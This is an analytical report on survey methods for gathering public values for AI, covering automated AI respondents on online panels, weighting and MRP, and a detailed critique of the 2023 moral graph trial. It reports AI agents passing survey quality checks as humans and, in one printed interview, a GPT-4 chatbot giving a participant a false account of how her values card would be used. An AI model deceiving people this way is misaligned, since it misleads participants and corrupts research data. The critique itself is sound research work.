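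However, 41 of the 46 suspected AI users came from Mechanical Turk, so this comparison mixes the effect of AI with that of the platform. Zhang, Xu and Alvero avoided that problem by comparing human answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT with text from language models. The models' text was again more uniform, and also more positive, especially about social groups.

### Automated respondents

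An automated agent can complete a whole survey without human help. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports that, in a test of 5,200 respondents from ten platforms, 11% to 16% of those on Mechanical Turk were automated, compared with 1% or less on every other platform.

Prolific paid for this study, and two of its authors work there. In a pilot, Prolific's detection tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who showed in 2025 that an AI agent could pass the usual quality checks, objects that outsiders cannot verify the results because Prolific has not released the tool (Retraction Watch, *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, 2026). The study also recruited only people with high approval ratings, so its figures may not apply to less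 selective samples.

Other researchers report much higher numbers. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people who took the tests in person. A failed test does not prove automation, because a distracted person at home may fail a test they would pass in a laboratory. Van der Stigchel and colleagues suspected automated respondents in one of their Prolific datasets, but in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* they accept a critic's demonstration that their evidence was insufficient.

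The Prolific-funded study found that differences between platforms in the quality of human answers mattered several times more than agents or AI-assisted writing. Companies that run their own panels did better than marketplaces that buy participants from many sources. Prolific runs its own panel and benefits from that conclusion, but Pew's evidence on bogus respondents also suggests that careless and dishonest people are a large part of the problem.

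### Quotas and weighting

With a quota on education, a vendor stops accepting graduates once enough have answered, which avoids the extreme weights that a lopsided sample needs. People who had not finished high school made up 10.4% of the Ipsos sample but only 0.7% of the Prolific sample, or about eleven people. To match the Ipsos share, the researchers would have to count each of these people about fifteen times.

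It is harder to say how much bias extra quotas remove. Moving from Prolific to Ipsos, which has quotas for education and income, changed support for the ban on sentient AI by nine points, but it also changed the pool of participants. According to a rough estimate in the discussion below the published comparison, Ipsos costs 40% to 50% more than Prolific and may take twice as long.

Weighting requires no extra interviews, but it reduces precision, and its measured benefits are modest. In the Axios–Ipsos vaccination survey, the full weights removed only about one point more bias than weights for age and gender alone. In the AI survey, most of the differences between Prolific and Ipsos remained after census weighting.

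Weighting can also do harm when participants lie about who they are. If a panel has too few young people and a bogus respondent claims to be 22, weighting makes the false answers count for more. Mercer and Lau therefore see little reason to expect the usual adjustments to work on opt-in samples without better ways to detect bogus respondents.

### Multilevel regression with poststratification

Ordinary weighting breaks down when a developer wants to correct for many traits at once. Four age bands, two sexes, four levels of education, four racial groups and a yes-or-no question about AI use make 256 combinations. A sample of 500 averages about two people per combination, and many combinations have none. Multilevel regression with poststratification uses a statistical model to estimate answers for these combinations.

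1. The developer divides the population into cells, one for each combination of traits, and finds out how many people belong to each.
2. A regression model estimates support in every cell from the effects of its age band, education and other traits. It can make an estimate for an empty cell because it has learned about each trait from people in other cells.
3. The model pulls estimates based on few people towards the average. This is the "multilevel" part.
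4. The developer averages the cell estimates, counting each cell according to its share of the population. This is poststratification.

For a single group, the third step works approximately like this:

estimate = (n/σ² × group average + 1/τ² × overall average) / (n/σ² + 1/τ²)

Here *n* is the number of participants in the group, σ² is the variance of answers within it, and τ² is the variance between groups. Suppose that 50% of all participants favour a rule, that σ² is 0.25, and that groups typically differ from the average by 10 points, so τ² is 0.01. If a group has five participants and four favour the rule, the model's estimate for that group is 55% instead of 80%. If a group has 100 participants and 80 favour it, the estimate is 74%.

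The fourth step corrects the panel's make-up. Suppose the model puts support at 65% among graduates who use AI, 45% among other graduates, 55% among non-graduates who use AI and 40% among everyone else. If these groups make up 45%, 10%, 25% and 20% of the panel, the panel's average is about 56%. If they make up 20%, 15%, 20% and 45% of the public, the corrected estimate is:

0.20 × 65% + 0.15 × 45% + 0.20 × 55% + 0.45 × 40% ≈ 49%

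The method needs no extra participants, but it needs population counts for every combination of traits. The census can supply these for age and education but not for AI use, which the developer would have to estimate from a good random survey. The method also pulls estimates for small groups towards the average, so a minority with unusual values will look more ordinary than it is.

Like weighting, the method assumes that panel members resemble other people in the same cell. The Prolific comparison casts doubt on this for questions about AI, since the traits in the researchers' model explained little of the gap in moral concern. A more sophisticated adjustment on the same traits might not do much better.

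### Oversampling and simulated respondents

Oversampling means recruiting more members of a small group than its share of the population, then weighting them back down in the overall result. Pew Research Center oversamples Asian Americans to get a more precise estimate for that group. In one survey of 5,119 people, it reported a margin of error of 1.6 points, compared with 1.4 for an equally weighted random sample of that size. The weights as a whole, including those that offset the oversample, therefore reduced the effective sample size by about a quarter.

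Oversampling reduces chance error but not selection bias. On an opt-in panel, recruiting more people who say they are Hispanic could also bring in more bogus respondents. The opt-in samples in Mercer and Lau's study already included hundreds of self-identified Hispanic respondents, and the average error was still nearly 11 points.

Some researchers propose adding simulated respondents to groups that have few real ones. They inexpensively do this by giving a language model a profile, such as a 24-year-old Hispanic woman in Texas, and recording its answers as if such a person had given them. Pew's Courtney Kennedy said research had shown that such systems can stereotype demographic groups, struggle to reflect Republican views and understate disagreement (quoted by the local news site FingerLakes1 in *Pew Research warns AI generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy*, 2026).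 The uniformity that Zhang, Xu and Alvero found in models' text is consistent with these problems.

Suppose that 60% of a group favours a rule and the developer has only 15 real participants from it, nine of them in favour. To enlarge the sample, the developer adds 35 simulated members, and the model gives the majority answer 90% of the time. Reported support rises to 81%, which is 21 points too high. The stated margin of error falls from 25 points to at most 14, so the result looks more reliable even though the developer has not consulted anyone new.

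### Random recruitment

Random recruitment has the clearest measured benefit. Mercer and Lau found that the average error of randomly recruited panels was 3.2 percentage points smaller than that of opt-in samples for all adults, and more than 7 points smaller for young adults and for Hispanic adults.

Random panels also offer little reward for fraud. Pew Research Center gives the example of someone who runs five automated accounts on opt-in panels and earns $30,000 a month at a dollar per survey. Members of Pew's own panel cannot open several accounts, and they take fewer than two surveys a month at an average of $11 each, so a cheat could earn about $22 a month.

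Random panels are expensive because the organisers have to recruit by post and maintain the panel for years. Few of the people they approach answer a given survey. The cumulative response rates in Mercer and Lau's three random panels were 1.4%, 3% and 7%. Random invitations therefore do not guarantee a random sample, as the overstated election turnout shows.

A developer who cannot afford random recruitment for long interviews could still ask a random panel and the interviewees the same few closed questions. If the two groups agree, the developer has some reason to trust the interviews. A ten-point difference would indicate roughly how large an error to expect on similar questions.

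## The moral graph trial of 500 Americans: who was asked

The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation that wants AI systems to follow values gathered from large numbers of people, ran the 2023 trial to test a method it calls moral graph elicitation. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) report the results in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* OpenAI paid for the work through a programme on democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Nearly 1,000 teams applied and ten received $100,000 each (OpenAI, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program*, 2024). Lowe was a researcher at OpenAI for most of the project.

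### The procedure

The institute recruited 500 people through Prolific and matched them to the US population on age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three messages that a user might send to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old behave when he refuses to do his homework. In the third, a user asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. Klingefjord and colleagues chose all three to be divisive.

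Participants then answered questions from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, first about what ChatGPT should consider when replying and then about their own choices. GPT-4 condensed each conversation into a values card, a short text listing what a person attends to when making a choice based on a value. About 97% of participants produced a card. If a card closely matched an earlier participant's, the software offered the earlier one, so that people with the same value would share a card.

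Participants also judged other people's values. Each read three short stories written by GPT-4 about a person who moves from one value to another, and said whether the person had become wiser. When a majority agreed, Klingefjord and colleagues drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. For example, an arrow leads from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity" in conversations where motivation is the problem. The finished moral graph has 85 values and 100 arrows.

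Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, an algorithm written to rank web pages, to find the best value for a given context. A value ranks high if arrows lead to it from many other values, and higher still if those values rank high.

### How many people stand behind each result

Klingefjord and colleagues do not state how many people chose each message. If people split evenly, about 167 discussed each one. At three judgments each, the 500 people made at most 1,500 judgments, an average of 15 for each of the 100 arrows. The real average is probably lower, because some judgments were about pairs of values that never got an arrow.

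| Group | People | Margin of error if they were a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 500 | 4.4 points |
| One scenario, if the choices were even | about 167 | 7.6 points |
| Conversations that mention personal experience of abortion | 60 | 12.7 points |
| Judges of one arrow, on average | at most 15 | about 25 points |

The judgments were probably also spread unevenly. GPT-4 wrote new stories throughout the trial, so values from early participants had more time to collect votes. The software also gave participants the stories closest in theme to their own value. An arrow between two religious values therefore tends to rest on the judgments of people who had brought up religious values themselves. These people may well be better judges of that pair, but agreement among most of them doesn't show that most of the 500 participants would agree.

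An earlier report, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* (October 2023), gives a different number of arrows. (DFT stands for Democratic Fine-Tuning, the project's earlier name.) It lists 71 candidate arrows with enough votes to consider, two of which the institute dropped because participants disagreed about which value was wiser. The institute used a stricter rule than the 2024 paper's majority vote, dropping a candidate if a substantial minority favoured the opposite direction or if the answers were too scattered among "wiser", "less wise", "unrelated" and "unsure".

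A looser rule on disagreement cannot explain the rise to 100 arrows, because only 71 candidates had enough votes. The institute may have lowered the minimum number of votes, in which case the extra arrows rest on fewer judgments than the others. Or it may have counted arrows differently. In the 2023 report an arrow can apply to a set of contexts, while the paper defines each arrow for a single context, so one arrow in the old count could be several in the new one. Klingefjord and colleagues do not explain the change.

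### Participants who choose their own topic

The institute balanced age, sex and party across the 500 as a whole. Participants then chose their own topic, so the three resulting groups might not have been balanced. Parents may have preferred the homework question, and people with firm views on abortion may have chosen the abortion question. Suppose 250 of the 500 are women, and 110 women and 57 men choose the abortion question. Women then make up 66% of that group, although they are half of the full sample.

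Letting participants choose their scenarios helps when the aim is to collect ideas, because people tend to pick subjects they know about, but it is a drawback for a developer who wants to report what Americans agree on. That developer could assign the scenarios at random, so that each group would differ from the whole sample only by chance, or fill the quotas separately for each scenario.

Even if the groups were balanced, people who join online panels would still differ from the public in other ways. In the 2024 comparison with Ipsos, for example, Prolific participants were less likely to have a religion. The institute did not match its participants on religion. This is an obvious gap because they were advising a Christian girl about abortion. OpenAI reports that some of the ten teams found online recruits more optimistic about AI, and that optimists tended to be more enthusiastic about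 how AI models behave. Most teams also had serious difficulty recruiting people with poor digital access.

Splitting the sample in three matters less for the collected values than for the arrows, since each arrow holds only in its own context. In another step, participants looked at six cards, some from their own scenario and some from the other two, and picked those they thought would be wise to apply in their own. They picked 38.2% of the cards from their own scenario and 38.3% of the others. This suggests that a value from one scenario can be useful in another, though the software had selected cards similar to the participant's own, which made a favourable answer more likely.

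### The "expert" value on abortion

Klingefjord and colleagues hope their method favors expertise without anyone deciding beforehand who the experts are. To test this, they treated women who had considered an abortion as the experts on the abortion message. A language model searched the transcripts and found 60 conversations in which the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common of the 20 values in those conversations was "Informed Autonomy", which came up in about 13 of the conversations (22%).

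As Klingefjord and colleagues added more judgments to the graph, Informed Autonomy rose to the top of the PageRank order. When they ranked values by direct votes instead, its position got slightly worse. This is an encouraging sign that the arrows hold information a plain vote would lose.

But the result depends on very few people. Even in a random sample, 13 conversations out of 60 is compatible with a true share from 11% to 32%. The other 47 conversations contained 19 other values, but Klingefjord and colleagues chart only the rise of Informed Autonomy. A stronger test would track all 20 values and compare them with the values of participants who had no such experience. If Informed Autonomy was just as common among those participants, its rise is not evidence that the method detects expertise.

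Sixty is also surprisingly high. If 167 people chose the abortion message and half of them were women, a count of 60 would mean that more than 70% of those women had considered an abortion. Perhaps far more than a third of participants chose that message, or women with relevant experience were especially likely to choose it. The search may also have overcounted, because the interview opens with the chatbot quoting the message "I am a christian girl and am considering getting an abortion", which a language model could wrongly attribute to the participant. Klingefjord and colleagues don't report checking the 60 conversations by hand.

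### The Polis comparison

For comparison, Klingefjord and colleagues ran two public votes on Polis, each with 300 Americans matched in the same way. One repeated Huang and colleagues' exercise, using 25 of its seed statements and its general request to help pick rules for a chatbot. The other asked only about the abortion message and used 25 opening answers from the chatbot interviews as seed statements. After taking part, the 500 interviewees rated their process higher than the Polis voters rated theirs on every legitimacy question that Klingefjord and colleagues compared.

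With random samples of 500 and 300, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 7 points. The most closely matched groups are the roughly 167 people who discussed abortion in an interview and the 300 who voted on it in Polis, and for them the margin is 9.5 points. So only large differences in the ratings are informative.

Besides using a different method, the interviewees had chosen their topic, while Polis participants were given one. People may enjoy a process more simply because they picked the subject. A fairer test would recruit one pool of people, give them all the same topic, and assign them at random to an interview or a Polis vote.

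### Do Republicans and Democrats converge?

The Meaning Alignment Institute claimed in its 2023 report that Republicans and Democrats came to agree on the values ChatGPT should use, despite their different views on abortion itself. Members of the two parties brought up slightly different values in the interviews, but the institute said that in many cases members of both parties judged a third value wiser than the ones they had started with.

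The institute confirmed this by searching its data for cases where a Republican favours value A, a Democrat favours value B, and each judges the same value C to be wiser than their own. The search found such cases, so at least some people in both parties accept the same values, but a single Republican and a single Democrat are enough for a match.

Suppose five Republicans who favour A judge the step from A to C, and five Democrats who favour B judge the step from B to C. Suppose also that only 20% of each party would accept the step. The chance that at least one person in a group of five accepts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, so the chance of a match, with at least one acceptance in each group, is 0.67 × 0.67, or 45%. If the graph contains ten such combinations, at least one match is almost certain, even though 80% of each party would reject each step.

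The small number of contested arrows is better evidence for convergence. If 80% of the people who judge an arrow accept it, and half of the judges are Republicans, then at least 60% of the Republicans accepted it. If only a third of the judges are Republicans, the minimum falls to 40%. The strict rule in the 2023 report therefore makes a clean split between the parties unlikely, provided that both are well represented among the judges. The simple majority rule in the 2024 paper does not, because an arrow stands even if nine Democrats accept it and six Republicans reject it.

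A direct test would report how many Republicans and how many Democrats accepted each arrow. But with 15 judges per arrow, there may be only about five from each party, which is too few to compare. Republicans made several hundred judgments across the whole trial, so the institute could at least compare how often each party accepts arrows overall. That would not show that the parties agree on any particular value, such as how to answer the Christian girl.

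### Good values and popular values

Klingefjord and colleagues think a chatbot should follow the wisest values rather than the most popular ones, and they do not try to measure how common each value is. They argue that people's values improve with experience, so averaging them would lose what the wisest people have learned and choose "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". In their view, if one participant knows a better way to talk to a frightened teenager, the chatbot should follow that person's value once others recognise that it is better, even if few people thought of it themselves.

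This defence is sound for collecting values, which does not require a representative sample. With 167 random people per scenario, a point that one person in a hundred would raise has an 81% chance of coming up, but a point that one in a thousand would raise has only a 15% chance.

The method also handles disagreement sensibly, because it can leave a gap in the graph instead of recording a consensus nobody reached. Klingefjord and colleagues left about 4% of conflicts between values unresolved, and a model trained on the graph would have to use its own discretion in those cases. They also found one small cycle, a ring of arrows in which each value counts as wiser than the one before it, and ignored its arrows. They expect more cycles on questions where one side can win only if the other loses, and suggest that developers might then build separate models for different users or hold a vote.

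### Majority votes and sampling error

The defence is weaker for the arrows. An arrow is an estimate that most people would call one value wiser than another, and a vote among 15 people can get this wrong by chance. The table gives the probability that a majority of randomly chosen judges accepts an arrow, given how many of the whole panel would accept it.

| Share of the panel that would accept the arrow | Majority among 15 judges | Majority among 150 judges |
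|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | practically zero |
| 40% | 21% | under 1% |
| 45% | 35% | 9% |
| 60% | 79% | 99% |
| 80% | over 99% | practically certain |

If a narrow majority of the panel would reject an arrow, a vote among 15 will still often create it. Chance hardly matters for arrows with very broad support. The institute dropped few candidates for disagreement, which suggests that many arrows belong in the bottom row, though the stories themselves may have produced some of that agreement. Klingefjord and colleagues do not report the votes for each arrow, and under majority rule a vote of 8 to 7 creates the same arrow as a vote of 15 to 0.

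One doubtful arrow can change which value ranks first. Suppose that in some context one arrow leads from X to Y and another from Y to Z. PageRank then ranks Z first. If the second arrow passed by 8 votes to 7, a single changed vote would remove it, and Y would rank first instead.

The same people might vote differently on another day. OpenAI reports that many teams in its programme found opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), researchers asked people the same questions about who should receive a scarce kidney ten times in two weeks, because a single answer cannot distinguish a settled view from a passing mood. In the moral graph trial, each participant judged a story once. If each of 15 judges had a 10% chance of answering differently a week later, an arrow that passed by 8 votes to 7 would disappear about a third of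 the time.

Selection bias can also decide whether an arrow enters the graph. Suppose 75% of people without a religion accept an arrow, but only 38% of religious people do. If 36% of the judges have no religion, as in the 2024 Prolific sample, 51% accept the arrow and it goes into the graph. If 22% have no religion, as in the Ipsos sample, only 46% accept it and it is left out. With these figures, recruiting more participants from Prolific, however many, would still produce an arrow that most people in the Ipsos sample would reject.

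The institute could find out which results are fragile without interviewing anyone else. It could draw 500 participants at random from the existing 500, allowing repeats, rebuild the graph from their judgments, and do this a thousand times. If a value wins its context in 950 of the thousand graphs, the result depends little on who happened to be sampled. A value that wins in only 550 could easily have lost with a different sample. In a new trial, an arrow with 60% support would need about 65 judges to have a 95% chance of getting a majority. A graph of 100 arrows would then need around 2,200 participants if each made three judgments.

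### Beyond the first 500

Klingefjord and colleagues recruited only Americans because of the cost. They acknowledge that the method may work less well in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. In 2023 the institute planned a global run with 100 scenarios instead of three, and put the cost of participants and computing at $50,000. That budget is small, because 167 people per scenario would mean 16,700 participants, leaving about $3 for each 15-minute interview and its computing.

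The global run does not seem to have appeared. No title in the Meaning Alignment Institute's list of posts, which goes up to February 2026, announces one. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which sets out a wider research programme, still uses the 2023 abortion case to illustrate the method.

The plan to train a model continued, but without the public's judgments. In 2024 Klingefjord and colleagues wrote that they were training a model on "a new, larger moral graph". The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Research Applications*, an undated list of projects, describes a large synthetic moral graph for the same purpose, which suggests that a language model produced the new graph. The institute trained *WiseLLama-8B*, a small open model from 2024, on synthetic conversations, using a chain of prompts to identify what deserved attention in each situation. In *Wise AI*, a grant application for that project,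 Klingefjord had warned that a moral graph might have to be bigger than expected to improve much on existing methods. The institute's list of posts includes no announcement of a model trained on the 500 Americans' graph, so it remains unknown whether users would prefer one.

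## The moral graph trial of 500 Americans: how the questions were put

GPT-4 wrote nearly all the text that participants responded to in the 2023 trial, from the interview questions to the cards and stories. The organisers had warned of "leading the witness" in the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, a design document from before the trial. They said the chatbot might give people cards that misrepresented their position, or even plant values that served whoever ran the system.

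### The scenarios

All three scenarios contain wording that could favour some answers. The message about abortion comes from "a Christian girl", which brings up religion before the participant has said anything and suggests she is young and needs guidance. The parent asks how to make a son "behave properly", which treats his refusal to do homework as bad behaviour rather than a possible sign that he is struggling at school. The third message calls the people at the Capitol on 6 January 2021 "rioters" and presupposes that they had weapons.

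Real users also write loaded messages, and a chatbot has to answer them as written. Loaded wording does little harm if the collected values guide replies to similar messages, but it becomes a source of bias when a developer applies those values more widely. Participants who want ChatGPT to consider a Christian girl's faith may not want it to bring up faith with a woman of 35 who hasn't mentioned religion. The institute could have measured this bias by giving random halves of the sample different versions of each message. A commenter on *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, a forum post announcing the 2024 paper, asked for data on how the results change when the process changes. The paper doesn't compare results from different versions of the scenarios, the interview questions or the stories.

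The chatbot asked what ChatGPT's reply should take into account, not what the reply should say. The Meaning Alignment Institute argues that people agree much more on this slightly more abstract question. Some of that agreement may come from leaving out the harder question of what to say. One participant may want ChatGPT to consider the girl's future because a baby could end her education, and another because she might regret an abortion. Both could approve a card about her future and still object to each other's preferred reply.

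The interview then turns to the participant's own life. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the best values for a chatbot may differ from those for a person in the same position, for instance in therapy. Someone who prays before making a decision may not want a chatbot to recommend prayer.

### Looking for a value beneath a slogan

Klingefjord and colleagues define a value by what a person pays attention to when making a choice. They count only criteria that the person sees as part of living well, not those that are just a means to an end. When someone picks a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, whether it allows an intimate conversation counts as a value, but whether it is open does not.

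Few people describe their values this way, so Klingefjord and colleagues gave GPT-4 four strategies for drawing them out. It usually began by asking what the participant pays attention to when making a choice based on the value. If the participant offered a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 could ask what good thing the rule is meant to enable. If that didn't work, it could ask for a personal story, or ask whom the participant admires and what that person would pay attention to.

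*Full-Stack Alignment* gives "Family Values" as an example of a slogan. The phrase may signal loyalty to a political camp or stand for a considered position on child welfare, and a follow-up question can help show which one a person means.

Asking what a rule is for assumes that it serves some further good. For a believer who holds that God forbids killing, the commandment may be the final reason. The Meaning Alignment Institute concedes in a footnote that some rules have no value beneath them, and that the chatbot then tends to find something else that matters to the person. The resulting card may describe something the person sincerely values, but it does not record what they think ChatGPT should do.

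The organisers filter answers on purpose. Their design document gives "white supremacy" as an example of a "bad value" and says the chatbot would interview someone who held it until it found a motive others can relate to, such as "protecting my community". The document also says that the Meaning Alignment Institute designed the interview to screen out groups' goals, and that developers should not use the method for questions where one side must lose. Many Americans see abortion as such a question, because they believe that either an unborn child's life or a woman's control over her body is at stake. An interview that recorded the rules people state alongside any values found beneath them would preserve this disagreement.

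Even a neutral conversation can change what people say they value. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, randomly assigned 200 American adults either to discuss a dilemma with a chatbot or to read fixed AI-written considerations about it. The chatbot's instructions mentioned no values and prohibited it from recommending a decision. People who chatted gave personal interests more weight relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task. Participants in the moral graph trial approved their cards at the end of the chat, when any such temporary shift would be strongest.

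According to *Our Tech*, Meaning Labs' web page on the interview method, the chatbot double-checks that it is not "incepting" values or settling on one that just sounds good. But the same chatbot does both the interview and the check.

### One interview from start to finish

Klingefjord and colleagues print one complete interview. They had a language model rate how ideological each participant's first answer was, and this participant's answer got the highest rating on abortion. She wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want, that life is sacred to God and that an abortion would be murder.

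The chatbot asked for a personal story, but the participant cited the commandment against killing and said that God had never exempted babies from it. When the chatbot asked again, she recalled a time in college when she thought she was pregnant. She said she would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself then, but that she had since matured in her faith and stopped being pro-choice.

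The conversation moved away from abortion at this point. The chatbot suggested that she values maturing and reflecting, and asked what she pays attention to in such moments. She mentioned other people's feelings, her own fear and the Bible. The chatbot then asked whether consulting the Bible helps her feel more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values. Both questions are leading because they make "yes" the easy reply and provide the words for it. She said yes to both, in almost the same words the chatbot had used.

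GPT-4 then produced a card titled "Religious Adherence", which says that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The card omits her views that abortion is murder and that life is sacred. It lists "feelings of loyalty and blessing", although she had used neither word.

When the chatbot asked whether the card was accurate and what she would change, one participant approved it on the condition that the user is a Christian. She explained that helping a Muslim or a Buddhist follow their faith would violate her own. Her condition changed the substance of the card from respecting every religion to supporting only Christianity.

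The chatbot did not change the card. It told her that the card was specific to her and "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users", then asked whether she was satisfied with it. When she said no, it asked a third time, now only about her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value, but the printed card does not include her condition.

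Before she agreed to the card, the chatbot gave her an account of its use that was false and contradicted the purpose of the trial. The Meaning Alignment Institute says it wants "one fine-tuned model" for Republicans, Democrats and people across cultures. Under that plan, her card could influence replies to Muslims and Buddhists but would not give her a version of ChatGPT with her own values.

The user in the scenario is a Christian, which meets her condition, so the card is arguably acceptable to her as long as developers use it only for that message. But Klingefjord and colleagues want cards to apply in new situations, and this card refers to "the user's religious beliefs" in general. Its context in the moral graph would not limit it to Christians, because a context is a short phrase such as "when advising someone in distress".

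Klingefjord and colleagues present the interview as a success because the card is much less ideological than her first answer. In the finished graph, her value leads to a wiser one called "Faith-anchored personal growth", which is even further from what she first wrote. Under that value, ChatGPT should consider a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience.

One interview cannot show how often this happened, particularly one that began with such an extreme answer. To find out, independent readers could check a random sample of interviews and mark every condition or prohibition missing from the card. They could also count how many people rejected a card before accepting it unchanged.

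### What fits on a card

Every values card has a title, a one-sentence instruction and a short list of things to pay attention to. This format can distinguish between ideas that share a name. Klingefjord and colleagues show three cards that could all be called "honesty". The first is about matching claims to the strength of the evidence, the second about avoiding misunderstanding, and the third about speaking in line with one's authentic self.

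In a talk on the method, Klingefjord and colleagues tell listeners to look at the list on each card and ignore the title and description, which are generated and "not super important". But participants saw the whole card when they approved it. A title like "Informed Autonomy" sounds good whatever the list below it contains, so some people may have approved a card for its title alone.

The card format also has no place for "only if" or "never". A list of things to notice can include the consequences of an abortion, but it cannot state that ChatGPT must never help someone get one, or must never discourage someone from getting one, so the limit affects people on both sides of the debate. According to the design document, GPT-4's wording makes it easier for people with different ideologies to embrace the same card. The Meaning Alignment Institute regards this as an advantage because it connects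 people through shared concerns, but it also means some of the agreement in the results comes from how GPT-4 wrote the cards. Adding a line for exceptions to each card would show how much agreement remains once people can state their conditions.

### Sharing an earlier participant's card

Before showing a participant the card GPT-4 had written from their interview, the software searched the existing cards for one with a similar list. GPT-4 then judged whether the two expressed the same value, using criteria such as whether people following either card would pay attention to exactly the same things. If it found a match, the participant saw the earlier card and said how well it represented them.

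About 485 people completed a card, and the final graph has 85 values. If each person contributed one card, roughly 400 people ended up with a card that began in someone else's interview. The collection of cards started empty, so early participants had more influence over its wording. For example, if the first religious participant's card was about adhering to one's faith in general, later participants with stricter views could have received the same card.

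Klingefjord and colleagues report that 95% of participants felt the shared card represented them well, and the researchers think they can raise this to 99%. But if people see only the shared card, they cannot notice what it leaves out. "Does this represent you?" is also a much easier test to pass than "Which of these represents you best?"

A blind comparison would be a more demanding test. In *AI and My Values* (2026), people compared two charts of their own values without knowing which came from an established questionnaire and which from a language model's reading of their chats. Seventy-five percent preferred the questionnaire's chart. The moral graph trial could have shown each participant three unlabelled cards: the one from their own interview, the proposed match and a stranger's. If many people chose the stranger's card, the 95% figure would mean little.

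### Stories about becoming wiser

The arrows in the moral graph depend on stories that GPT-4 wrote in several steps. It first grouped values that could plausibly be wiser or less wise versions of each other. For each pair, it explained what both values were really about, what the shift to the second value had clarified about the first, and how each item on the first card's list looked from the perspective of the second. It then turned this reasoning into a short first-person story, which participants read with the two cards.

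Klingefjord and colleagues reproduce the story behind the arrow from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity". The narrator used to rely on discipline and routine but felt exhausted and uninspired. A conversation with a friend about astronomy led to hours of eager research, and the narrator concluded that curiosity makes growth more enjoyable and sustainable. Participants then judged whether the narrator had become wiser.

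The story makes it hard to answer "no", because the narrator struggles with the first value, does well with the second and describes the change as a realisation. GPT-4 could as easily have written the opposite story, about someone who dropped one hobby after another until a strict routine helped them finish something. The printed story is also about an adult's interest in astronomy, but the scenario is about a 10-year-old boy who refuses to do his homework. A participant could reasonably think that the narrator had become wiser and still believe that the boy needs firm rules.

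Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write the stories this way to suggest a gain in wisdom. They wanted to know whether the second value clarifies what mattered about the first, or balances it with something else that matters, rather than which value people like better. They found that people could judge whether a value did this when given a story. They also compare the stories to deliberative democracy, in which people hear reasons before they vote. Afterwards, 70.3% of participants said they had learned something about other people's values.

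People in a deliberation normally hear reasons on both sides, but participants in this trial read one argument, written by the same model that had chosen the pair of values. They could reject the model's proposals but not make their own. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is vulnerable to the model's biases and that someone still needs to find out how far a convincing story can sway people. They suggest replacing the generated stories with real ones from participants' interviews.

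A bias in the stories would also affect the PageRank order. If GPT-4 tends to write stories in which people grow by respecting autonomy, more arrows will lead to values about autonomy, and these values will rise in the ranking as the judgments accumulate. Such a bias could explain the rise of "Informed Autonomy", which Klingefjord and colleagues attribute to the expertise of women who had considered an abortion.

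### Saying yes without a view

A simplified example shows how much a persuasive story could matter. Suppose that people have no view about which of two values is wiser, but after reading the story, 65% of them say that the person became wiser. A general tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes would have the same effect. With 15 judges, an arrow needs at least eight votes in favour. The chance of getting them is the sum of the binomial probabilities:

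P(8 or more of 15) = Σ C(15, k) × 0.65ᵏ × 0.35¹⁵⁻ᵏ for k = 8 to 15 ≈ 0.89

If there were 100 such pairs of values, about 89 would become arrows, although nobody had a view on any of them. More participants would make a false arrow even more likely. With 100 judges, an arrow needs at least 51 votes, and the chance of getting them is over 99%.

The real procedure had some protection against this because participants could answer "not sure". Suppose half of the people without a view choose this option and 65% of the others still say yes. Then only 32.5% of all judges say yes, and the chance of a majority among 15 falls to about 8%. With 100 judges it is practically zero. This protection works only if the "not sure" answers count towards the total. If the software ignored them, the remaining votes would still split 65 to 35 in favour of the arrow.

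In the version the Meaning Alignment Institute described in 2023, the software also discarded arrows when the answers were too scattered. It measured scatter by entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same answer and 2 bits when four options get equal shares. A 65 to 35 split has an entropy of 0.93 bits, so a strict limit would exclude it, but a 90 to 10 split has only 0.47 bits and could pass. The more persuasive a story is, the more the votes look like real agreement, so this check is least likely to catch the most persuasive stories.

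The institute discarded few candidate arrows over disagreement among participants. This could mean that Americans broadly agree about which values are wiser, but very persuasive stories would produce the same result.

### Telling each story in both directions

The simplest way to tell these explanations apart is to write two equally good stories for every pair of values, one for each direction, and randomly show each participant one of them. The table shows hypothetical results for discipline and curiosity.

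| "Wiser" after moving to curiosity | "Wiser" after moving to discipline | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | People think curiosity is wiser |
| 80% | 75% | People accept almost any well-told change |
| 60% | 10% | People lean towards curiosity, and many are unsure or see no gain |

A researcher who has tested only the first story can't tell the first two rows apart. Half the difference between the two percentages roughly measures people's real preference. It is 30 points in the first row and 2.5 in the second.

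Both changes could plausibly be gains, since a rigid person can learn from curiosity and a scattered person can learn from discipline. If so, the graph should have no arrow between the two values in that context, or should name the kind of person each arrow applies to.

A trial of the original size would be large enough for this test. Its 500 participants would make 1,500 judgments, 750 in each direction, which would measure average approval for each direction to within about 4 percentage points, or slightly more because each person makes three judgments. Measuring approval of individual arrows that precisely would take many more participants. A third group could see only the two cards, which would show how much the stories affect approval.

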